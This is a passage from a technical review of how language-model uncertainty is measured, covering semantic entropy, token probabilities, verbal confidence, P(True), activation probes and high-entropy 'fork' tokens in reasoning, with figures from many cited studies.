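The product of top-1 probabilities did best in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and its overall lead was statistically significant. On full sentences from instruction-tuned models, which are closest to ordinary chatbot use, the discrete form was slightly ahead and every method was weak. Farquhar and colleagues' average of 0.79 for semantic entropy also came from full sentences. The two teams used different models and graders, and their datasets only partly overlapped, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the gap.

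The derivation doesn't answer the objection that the most likely string can have a low probability because its meaning has many phrasings. Applying the same rule to meanings would give one minus the probability of the most likely meaning, the quantity Nakkiran and colleagues found to be calibrated in base models. Aichberger and colleagues left that version for later work because it requires sampling.

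Sampling noise probably explains much of their result. If a model puts 0.90 of its probability on one meaning, ten samples will all agree about 35% of the time. At 0.99, they will all agree about 90% of the time. Discrete semantic entropy is 0 whenever all the samples agree, so it often can't rank two such questions, while the top-1 probabilities might. The opposite problem arises when every sample lands in its own group. Semantic entropy then equals the ungrouped entropy, and the discrete form takes the same value for every such question (2.30 with ten samples). *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes this failure and replaces the groups with degrees of similarity between pairs of replies. Its method outperformed semantic entropy across nine datasets of question answering, summarisation and translation.

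Huang and colleagues found that their comparison of uncertainty measures changed with the cut-off for counting an answer as correct, so they proposed a test with no cut-off. It checks whether answer quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. For GPT-3.5-turbo on trivia questions, sequence probability did better on this test than a measure based on the similarity of sampled replies.

A compromise that takes less compute is to group candidate tokens instead of whole replies. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) generates one answer and pools the probabilities of candidates that have similar internal representations or match as prefixes. Across six models, this improved on plain probability by 0.03 to 0.06 on questions from Google searches and by 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA. In the Paris example, though, the method would have to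 group "It" with "Paris", and the token "It" alone doesn't show that it leads to the same answer.

### Errors in grouping and errors that repeat

Semantic entropy depends on a judge to group replies correctly by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 cases by hand, and their judge was right on 92.7% of them for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA. Whether two replies mean the same thing can also depend on the purpose. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The judge put them in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

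Grouping assumes that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A judge's verdicts don't always satisfy this, as Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. The entropy can then depend on the order of the replies, because the usual procedure takes them in turn and compares each with the first member of every existing group. Suppose the judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three form one group and the discrete entropy is 0. If A comes first, C starts its own group and the entropy is 0.64.

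Farquhar and colleagues' method targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, and the semantic entropy will be close to 0. The top-1 probability can fail in the same way, since the model may also assign the misconception a high probability.

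Token probability did better than semantic entropy in one test on such questions. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures on TruthfulQA, the dataset of popular misconceptions, with six Llama models. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.63, while a score built from the least probable tokens of the answer had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.68 and did better on five of the six models. Repeated errors are a likely reason for semantic entropy's poor result, though Ma and colleagues suggest instead that sampling can't show when a model has several good answers.

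Reinforcement learning could make repeated errors more common. Yu and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone treats all wrong answers the same, so a model can learn to repeat one of them without penalty. In their experiments on three models, training with this reward changed the average AUROC of semantic entropy by no more than 0.02. When they added a reward for right answers that agree with one another and wrong answers that differ, the average AUROC rose from 0.74–0.79 before training to 0.80–0.87 after.

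### Questions with several right answers

Grouping answers by meaning removes variation in wording, but a question can also have right answers that differ in meaning. If a model is asked for a prime number below 10 and divides its probability equally among the four right answers, its semantic entropy is 1.39 nats, as high as if it were guessing among four equally likely dates. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) criticises semantic entropy for treating a variety of valid answers as uncertainty.

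Most tests of uncertainty measures hide this weakness because they use questions with one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) found that current measures did well on such questions but performed close to random guessing on ambiguous ones. *MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC fell further on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous questions, most of which still called for a single answer.

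*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of ambiguity to measures of semantic uncertainty improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested. The method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or not, and many subjects have no such labels.

### Separating ignorance from free choice without resampling

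Other researchers have looked inside the model for the missing information. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) studies single tokens in ordinary text. A model that spreads its probability widely after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is right. The same spread after "Vänern is" may only reflect that many continuations are reasonable.

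Ahdritz and colleagues labelled tokens without human judgement by running a small and a large model on the same text. If the small model was uncertain and the large one nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as ignorance. If both were uncertain, they counted it as free choice. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

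For Llama models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the main test used tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The probe's AUROC was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for the small model's own entropy. This gap is partly due to the test's design, which deliberately compared tokens with similar entropy. Across all tokens, the entropies of the two models were strongly correlated. The test also left out borderline cases, and including them lowered the probe's accuracy from about 85% to about 75%. A probe trained on Wikipedia still had an AUROC of 0.79 on computer code, so it had learned more than patterns specific to one kind of text.

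A second method used a large model only to check the results. The researchers put the prompt and one candidate completion in front of the same prompt, then measured how readily the small model copied the candidate. They expected the model to copy it when it lacked a fact, and to keep giving probability to other completions when it had a free choice. This gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on Llama models but was no better, or barely better, than chance on Pythia models. If neither the large nor the small model knows a fact, the large model's label will also wrongly be free choice. The probe is trained on such mistakes, whereas for the copying method they only distort the measured AUROC.

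Ma and colleagues look instead at the raw scores before the softmax. When they asked a Llama 2 model to name a president, the most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, although "Barack" and "Abraham" would both have started a correct answer. Commas also look uncertain by their probability, because other words could often take their place. Ma and colleagues argue that high raw scores for several tokens indicate that the model knows several good continuations, while low scores for all of them indicate ignorance. Their method, LogTokU, takes the $K$ highest scores $\alpha_k$ and defines the ignorance part of the uncertainty as

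$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

With two candidates, scores of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do scores of 4 and 2. But EU is 0.05 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. LogTokU multiplies EU by a measure of how evenly the scores are spread, and rates an answer by its least reliable tokens. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.80, higher than that of probability, entropy and semantic entropy on all six models.

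The theory behind LogTokU is weaker than these results. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the training loss unchanged, so minimising the loss can't by itself make a network give higher scores to familiar questions. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss so that one term penalises large scores, but the rewritten loss has the same value as before, so the other terms must cancel the penalty. If raw scores do reflect familiarity, the cause must be something else in training or the network's structure.

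Raw scores also rise when a prompt contains false information. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election and asked who the president was. The model repeated the false name and gave it higher raw scores than it had given its answer without the claim. They then altered the supporting passages for 3,000 questions and tested three models. When a false passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, epistemic uncertainty (EU) stayed low. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

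## The case for a second judgement after the answer

Token probability and semantic entropy both come from the process that produces answers. If a model has learned a mistake well, it can give the wrong answer a high probability, and its samples can all agree. Some researchers therefore have the model judge its completed answer in a separate step. The judgement may be a confidence stated in words or numbers (verbal confidence), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true, or a value that researchers read from its internal activations.

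### First-order and second-order confidence

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the most developed argument for this view, using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order account, one signal determines both a choice and the confidence in it. For example, someone judging which of two lights is brighter picks the one the evidence favours, and is confident if that evidence is strong. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation, which can indicate that the choice was wrong.

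In a language model, the token probabilities are the first-order signal. Under greedy decoding they are highest for the answer the model gives, so Kumaran and colleagues argue that these probabilities offer no basis for concluding that the answer is wrong. A later evaluation might offer one, because the network can then process the question and the finished answer together. They compare the first-order signal to recall in human memory, and the later evaluation to recognition. A person who can't recall an actor's name and guesses may still recognise that the guess is wrong.

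If a calibrated model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.3, that answer is wrong 70% of the time, even though every alternative is less likely. A low top-1 probability is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't identify a better one. Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer when answers have several tokens. Suppose a model gives "New" a probability of 0.55, split evenly between "New York" and "New Orleans", and "Boston" 0.45. Greedy decoding starts with "New" and ends with an answer whose probability is 0.275, so the token probabilities alone favour "Boston". Only experiments can show whether a later judgement adds information about errors.

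### Which errors a model notices

Kumaran and colleagues gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model. The model first wrote a short answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a second prompt, the researchers showed it the answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. In a third, they asked what it now believed the correct answer was. They also recorded the average log-probability of the first answer's tokens, which are the top-1 tokens under greedy decoding.

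The first answer was right 75.5% of the time. The model endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers then tested which scores predicted whether it would endorse or reject a wrong answer:

| Score | AUROC for the model's verdict, wrong answers only | AUROC for whether the first answer was right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
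| Verbal confidence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Probe of activations | 0.96 | – | – |

Log-probability did no better than chance at predicting which errors the model would detect, while verbal confidence did much better. The paper's appendix gives 0.53 and 0.70 for the same comparison, which supports the same conclusion. The probe was trained to predict the verdict from the activations at the line break just after the answer. The request to verify comes later in the prompt, so the model had largely formed its verdict before that request.

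Another experiment tested whether these activations affect the verdict or only correlate with it. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, the model lost nearly all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, recovered about 74% of that ability.

This is good evidence that a second judgement exists and differs from the token probability. But a score that predicts the model's own verdict well does not necessarily predict correctness well. Log-probability ranked first answers by correctness slightly better than verbal confidence did, though it was worse calibrated. The verdicts themselves were a weak guide to correctness. About five in six rejected answers were wrong, but the model rejected fewer than one answer in ten, and only about 81% of the answers it endorsed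 were right. A score that reproduced the verdicts would have an AUROC for correctness of about 0.65, well below the 0.76 of log-probability.

The advantage of verbal confidence also varied. With the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, log-probability predicted the verdict better over all answers (0.75 against 0.70), and verbal confidence predicted it better only among wrong ones. When Gemma labelled the logical relation between two sentences, verbal confidence had an AUROC of just 0.57 for the verdict on wrong answers.

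The model could not always fix the errors it noticed. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after the third prompt. Among wrong answers that the model changed, verbal confidence barely predicted which changes would succeed (0.52), and a probe did only somewhat better (0.61).

### Commitment and correctness

If verbal confidence predicts the verdict better than it predicts the truth, it may measure something other than the chance of being right. An earlier DeepMind paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), found that Gemma forms its confidence automatically as it finishes an answer and retrieves it when prompted. When the researchers copied the activations after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one, Gemma's stated confidence fell. These activations explained much of the variation in verbal confidence that token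 probabilities did not, which the researchers took as evidence of a richer evaluation of the answer.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what this evaluation tracks. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. A later prompt let each model show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". For the four models that answered without reasoning first, the probability of the chosen option letter predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. Across all the tests, verbal confidence predicted the decision to show the answer better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. The letter probability predicted both about equally well.

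Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence that the letter probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. That probably explains much of the Gemma result too, since endorsing an answer is also a way of committing to it. In the four reasoning models, however, verbal confidence ranked answers better than token probability did in four of the seven available comparisons.

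The first-order signal also did better than the original argument would suggest. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple choices between two options, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. It measured the gap between the raw scores of the two answers, which is the signal that made the choice. Among equally difficult images, answers with a larger gap were more often right. When a model got an easy image wrong, the gap was usually small. The same pattern appeared when models judged which of two cities had more people. In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correctness, but it no longer shrank for errors on easier images.

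In one of these tests, the model's second judgement matched a stated threshold poorly. The prompt told the model to withhold an answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. The model withheld 87.7% of its answers, although 91.2% of the withheld answers were right. The answers it kept were almost all correct, so its ranking was useful even though its threshold was far too strict. The paper suggests that the two kinds of signal may work at different levels, with verbal confidence adding a broader evaluation to the evidence behind the choice.

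### P(True)

An older way to get a second judgement is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. The prompt shows the model its own answer with two options, (A) True and (B) False, and P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This is also a token probability, but because the options are fixed and the model gives its judgement in one token, the probability isn't split among different phrasings of the same answer.

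Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on short-answer tasks, but generating those samples removes the method's computational advantage over sampling-based methods.

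Models are worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. On a subset of 1,929 questions, Gemma endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, and 2% of answers from unrelated subjects. This may be partly because a model's own mistakes are more plausible to it, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that chat models were more confident in their own answer than in the same answer attributed to the user.

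*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared P(True) with the probabilities of the answer options in five small models. On hard school science questions, P(True) raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.56 to 0.89. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, it raised the same model's AUROC only from 0.59 to 0.67, and lowered that of a distilled DeepSeek model from 0.61 to 0.49. So the second judgement helped least where a model was likely to have learned the mistake, which is the case that motivates using it. The baseline was also fairly weak. It averaged the log-probabilities of each option's full text, which leaves it open to the competition between phrasings that Holtzman and colleagues described, and summing the log-probabilities often did better.

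### Asking for a number

The best-known evidence for verbal confidence comes from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude models and a Llama 2 chat model for an answer and the probability that it was correct. In a variant, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. For ChatGPT, the calibration errors were:

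| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Science questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Most of the improvement on the science questions came from listing alternative answers. When they gave only a single guess, both Claude models stated probabilities that were worse calibrated on those questions than the agreement among their samples.

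Tian and colleagues did not read any token probabilities, though many later papers cite their result as an improvement over them. Most of the models were closed, so they estimated each model's probabilities from ten samples. The advantage was mainly in calibration. On TriviaQA, agreement among GPT-4's samples was slightly better for choosing which answers to keep than its stated probability after one guess.

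Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show why comparisons of stated confidence with actual token probabilities have disagreed. They held answers from five instruction-tuned models (7 to 9 billion parameters) and their stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before each answer when computing its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.76 when computed after the prompt that had produced the answer, against 0.70 for stated confidence, and its average ECE was lower (0.31 against 0.43). Its AUROC fell to 0.57 when computed after only the bare question, though its average ECE was still 0.31. A study that uses only the bare question will tend to find that stated confidence ranks answers better, but it is measuring an answer's probability in a context where the model did not write it.

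### Confidence that hardly varies

In later tests, models often stated high confidence almost regardless of the question. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 on each of 250 questions about formal fallacies. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave 100 every time, though at most about 70% of their answers were right, so the score did not help identify the mistakes. Asking the models to think again did not reliably help either, since GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 changed so many right answers that their accuracy fell.

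Small models show the same fault. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported nearly maximum confidence over 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to give a number, but in 14% when it could use words. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the first-token probabilities were widely spread. In those cases, a low top-1 probability would have revealed uncertainty that the stated confidence did not.

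*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation to a small set of network components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Intervening on only ten of them greatly improved calibration. The language of the question can also widen the gap between the two measures. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in English and African languages. Stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages the ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. Token probability ranked answers better in both English and the African languages.

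The token probabilities of the written number retain some of the lost information. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits the model could have written. Suppose a model writes "95", but gave the first digit a probability of 0.6 for 9 and 0.4 for 6, with 5 as the second digit either way. The average is 83, compared with 95 if the model had been certain to write 95. The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with interfaces that return only text.

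### Reading correctness from the activations

Researchers can also train a probe on answers marked right or wrong, which avoids relying on the model's own words. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor, P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone how likely the model is to answer correctly. They trained the whole network, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged. On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86. On a task of predicting the last word of a passage, it reached 0.61 when trained only on trivia and 0.85 when trained on several tasks, including that one.

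Probes for correctness have scored lower than the 0.96 for Gemma's verdicts. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 for such probes on questions where verbal confidence was close to chance. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained two probes on the activations just after the answer. One predicted whether the model would later commit to the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66, about the same as a combination of the letter probability and two forms of verbal confidence.

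## Does a low probability mark a hard decision or a free choice of words?

A judgement made after the answer gives one score for the whole response, while token probabilities give a value at every position, so they might also show where the model settled on its answer. This is most useful when a model reasons before it answers. By the time it writes "the answer is B", the reasoning has usually determined the answer, and "B" has a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Signs of uncertainty are more likely to appear earlier in the text.

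A low top-1 probability is a natural place to look for hard decisions, because no token is clearly favored and whichever one the system picks becomes part of the input for every later step. If the probability is split between "increases" and "decreases", the word picked determines whether the model goes on to explain a rise or a fall. If it is split between "Okay" and "Alright", the model may well write the same thing after either word. The probabilities can be identical in these two cases, so only experiments can show how often a low probability marks a real decision.

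### Testing for forks by resampling

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) defines a fork as a token that, if exchanged for another likely token, leads to a very different outcome. For example, a model asked to name the current British head of state may begin with "The current year is". If it continues with 2021, it will probably answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it continues with 2024, King Charles. The definition doesn't depend on how probable either year was, so researchers can find the forks first and then look at the probabilities.

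The test has three steps:

1. Generate a response by always picking the top token, and record the leading candidates at every position.
2. At each position, insert each candidate that has a probability of at least 5%, and let the model complete the text 30 times from there.
3. Extract the final answer from every completion, and compare the answers that follow the different candidates.

Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when token $w$ stands at position $t$. The distribution just before the model picks a token is the average over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

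$$o_t = \sum_w p(w)\,o_{t,w}$$

Suppose the model answers "Queen Elizabeth" 95% of the time after writing "2021" and 5% of the time after writing "2024", and answers "King Charles" the rest of the time. The straight-line distance between the two answer distributions is 1.27, close to the maximum of 1.41. If the model were only choosing between two ways of introducing the year 2021, it might answer "Queen Elizabeth" 95% of the time after one and 93% after the other, a distance of 0.03.

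The averaging formula also sets a limit on how much a probable token can change. Suppose a particular final answer has a chance of $x$ before the model picks a token. If the model writes a token whose probability is $p$, the chance becomes $a$. If it writes anything else, the chance is $b$ on average. Then

$$x = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a - x = (1-p)(a-b)$$

Because $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, the change $a-x$ can't be larger than $1-p$ in either direction. Writing a token with a probability of 0.99 therefore changes the chance of any answer by at most one percentage point, and a token that changes it by 50 points must have had a probability of 0.5 or less at the temperature used for sampling. But a low $p$ doesn't guarantee a large change. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, as they may be for "Okay" and "Alright", the chance of the answer stays the same however low $p$ is.

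In one published trace, a Qwen3 reasoning model was answering a multiple-choice question about anatomy. Its chance of reaching the right answer rose from about 30% to about 80% after it wrote, correctly, that something lay "anterior and lateral to this muscle". These rates were estimated by sampling 20 new continuations from each position. The word "anterior" had a probability of only 14%. If the whole rise came at that word, the other candidates led to the right answer only about 22% of the time. With 20 continuations, each rate is uncertain by about 15 points, and because the trace was hand-picked, it can't show how common such shifts are. The 14% is also the probability of the token the model sampled, which may not have been the most likely one. The top-1 probability at that position could have been as high as 86%, so a developer who recorded only top-1 probabilities might have noticed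 nothing unusual.

Bigelow and colleagues ran their test on GPT-3.5, with 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They measured whether the distribution of final answers changed abruptly anywhere along the response. They also measured the survival rate, which is the chance that sampling a token at every position would never pick one that led to a very different distribution of final answers (a distance above 0.6).

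| Task | Responses with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 30% | 0.33 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Stories with two possible endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The measures differ in the coin-flip row, where the responses GPT-3.5 wrote never changed course, but sampling would usually have led it onto another path at some point. Even if each of 20 positions has only a 5% chance of taking a different branch, the chance of avoiding all those branches is 36%. A position can therefore be a fork even when its top-1 probability is 0.95, because an unlikely token there can lead to a different path.

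Some of the forks were clear decisions. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29% at the start of the final value. The equation it had just written came to 8.9, the correct answer, but it wrote 9.8. The fairly low top-1 probability marked where the answer went wrong. In a question about an American actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". Almost every continuation then ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40% at the first token of the response and close to 100% at the last, so an estimate taken only at the last token would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

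Other forks occurred where readers would not expect them. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether GPT-3.5 opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". The parenthesis only introduced an unnecessary detail. Both amounts were wrong (the correct answer was 21), so a fork does not always separate a right answer from a wrong one.

These results come from a single older model, and the method ignores candidates with a probability below 5%, however much they would change the answer. Analysing one response also took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars. Zur, Bigelow and colleagues report a possible shortcut in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They found that a model's activations partly predicted the distribution of its future answers. The model was also easier to steer, by changing its activations,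 at tokens where it was more uncertain, which fits the idea that the answer is not yet settled at those tokens.

### High-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning

Resampling every position takes so much compute that many researchers use entropy instead and call high-entropy tokens forks. High entropy usually goes with a low top-1 probability, but not always. If the top token has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1 is spread evenly over a thousand candidates, the entropy is about 1.02 nats, which is higher than for an even split between two tokens.

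Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, recorded more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01. If the entropy is in nats, their top-1 probability must have been above 0.998. A fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Among frequent tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "suppose" and "because", which often begin a new step or change the direction of the reasoning. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest average entropy.

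To test whether the uncertain fifth mattered more, Wang, Yu and colleagues gave it a different temperature from the rest. Lowering the temperature at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it at the others, which could turn the text into nonsense. The second result is weaker evidence for forks than the first. Even if the high-entropy tokens were all free choices of words, a higher temperature would do little harm there, while at near-certain tokens it would introduce spelling and arithmetic errors. The first result is harder to explain that way, because a change of wording should not affect how many problems the model solves.

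In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes many solutions, and training makes the tokens of the correct ones more likely. The researchers also tried letting only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy contribute to these updates. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 70.7%, compared with 66.6% when all tokens contributed. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% rather than 61.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way. Training on only the other four fifths gave much worse results.

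This is strong evidence that the high-entropy tokens as a group include most of the choices that matter for solving these problems, but much weaker evidence that any particular one of them matters. Suppose a response of 1,000 tokens contains 20 choices that matter, and 18 of them are among the 200 tokens with the highest entropy. Training on those 200 tokens would probably work well because it would cover nearly all the choices that matter, even though the other 182 tokens were free choices of words. But if a developer paused the model at every high-entropy token to ask the user for a decision, 182 of the 200 interruptions would be unnecessary.

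*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models position by position before and after reinforcement learning. Training changed the top-ranked token at only 1 to 4% of positions, and the new top token was almost always one that the original model had ranked in its top five. The original model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high at these positions as elsewhere.

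They then let the original model solve problems, but swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly, but the match was guaranteed. Both models always picked their top token, so the swaps reproduced the trained model's own solutions. A more informative version swapped tokens only where the original model's entropy was above 1.2. Its accuracy equalled the trained model's for one pair of models, came close for a second, and was well above the original model's for the other two. The disagreements that affected accuracy therefore seem to lie mostly at high-entropy positions. However, even if all the disagreements were among the top fifth of tokens by entropy, they would make up only about 5 to 20% of that group.

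### How many uncertain tokens are forks

Much of the disagreement about forks comes from confusing how many forks have a low probability with how many low-probability tokens are forks. The limit of $1-p$ and the training experiments suggest that most of the important forks have a low probability. But someone who sees a low probability and wants to know what it means needs to know how many low-probability tokens are forks, and the evidence suggests that most are not.

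Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with what they call planning tokens. These belong to phrases that direct the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach" or "we can use the fact that". They found these phrases automatically by grouping phrases of similar meaning and keeping the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that 30% were planning tokens. The rest mostly reflected variations in phrasing or calculation.

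The researchers chose planning tokens by their wording, not their effect, so the 10% figure does not estimate how many uncertain tokens are forks. The digit that turned 8.9 into 9.8 was a fork but would not count as planning, and a phrase such as "let's consider the case" may introduce a step that the model would have taken anyway. A training experiment in the same paper still supports the view that most uncertain tokens are not real decisions. Rewarding one model for higher entropy at every token made its text longer and more varied but did not consistently improve its accuracy, whereas giving extra weight to planning tokens did improve it. If most uncertain tokens were real decisions, more variety at all of them should have helped more.

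*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives an example of a false fork. The paper's models read company reports and decided whether two figures referred to the same fact. At one position, a model split its probability between "company" and "company's", so the entropy was high, but either token would have led to the same conclusion.

To remove such cases, Pang and colleagues took the five tokens with the highest entropy in each response, replaced each with three alternatives in turn, and generated ten continuations for every replacement. They counted a token as a fork only if, for at least one alternative, more than half of the continuations ended in a different answer. In one response, the forks determined which accounting item a figure described, whether it belonged to 2023 or 2024, and whether the two figures were "different" or "consistent". This is a practical way to check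 a suspected fork, although it takes 150 continuations per response. It tests only high-entropy tokens, so it can't find forks anywhere else.

Opening words are another source of harmless uncertainty. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the tokens that most often had low probabilities in reasoning by nine models. Many were words such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which could replace one another without affecting the argument. Others were words of doubt, including "confuse" and "misunderstood", which the researchers took as signs of real uncertainty. An average over all low-probability tokens mixes both kinds. The average can still be useful for comparing whole responses, but in one case it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

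Looking at the candidate tokens as well as their probabilities often shows whether the model faces a hard decision or a free choice of words. Choosing between "9" and "8" is plainly a decision, while choosing between "Okay" and "Alright" is only a matter of wording. But the parenthesis in the electricity problem would have looked as harmless as "Okay" or "Alright", so inspecting the candidates can't replace resampling when the stakes are high.

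Researchers also disagree about what entropy measures within a piece of reasoning. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (July 2026) reviews methods for shortening reasoning, some of which delete low-entropy text as predictable filler while others delete high-entropy text as noise. The study compared both approaches with random deletion on six models from three families, having each model answer immediately from the shortened reasoning. Keeping the sentences with the highest or lowest average entropy generally worked no better than keeping random sentences. With gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, when at least half of the text was removed, random selection kept 78 to 90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60 to 89% for high-entropy sentences and 40 to 79% for low-entropy ones.

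Keeping single tokens with low entropy did help in mathematics, but not in other subjects. The study traced this to numbers. A digit has few plausible alternatives once the context calls for a number, so its entropy tends to be low, yet it carries much of the content. A high probability therefore doesn't show that a token is unimportant to the reader or to later steps.

This experiment counts against treating entropy as a general measure of importance, but it does not refute the results on forks. It tested which parts of a finished text a model needs to state the answer, whereas resampling tests which choices would have changed the text. Once a model has chosen between two methods, it may no longer need the word that introduced the method. Averaging entropy over a sentence also hides a single uncertain token among many certain ones.

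### Low-probability tokens in code

Resampling compares a model's outputs only with each other, but code can be checked against an outside standard, because programmers can find the mistakes and tests can confirm the fixes. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested whether low-probability tokens would help programmers find mistakes in code from Codex, an early OpenAI model.

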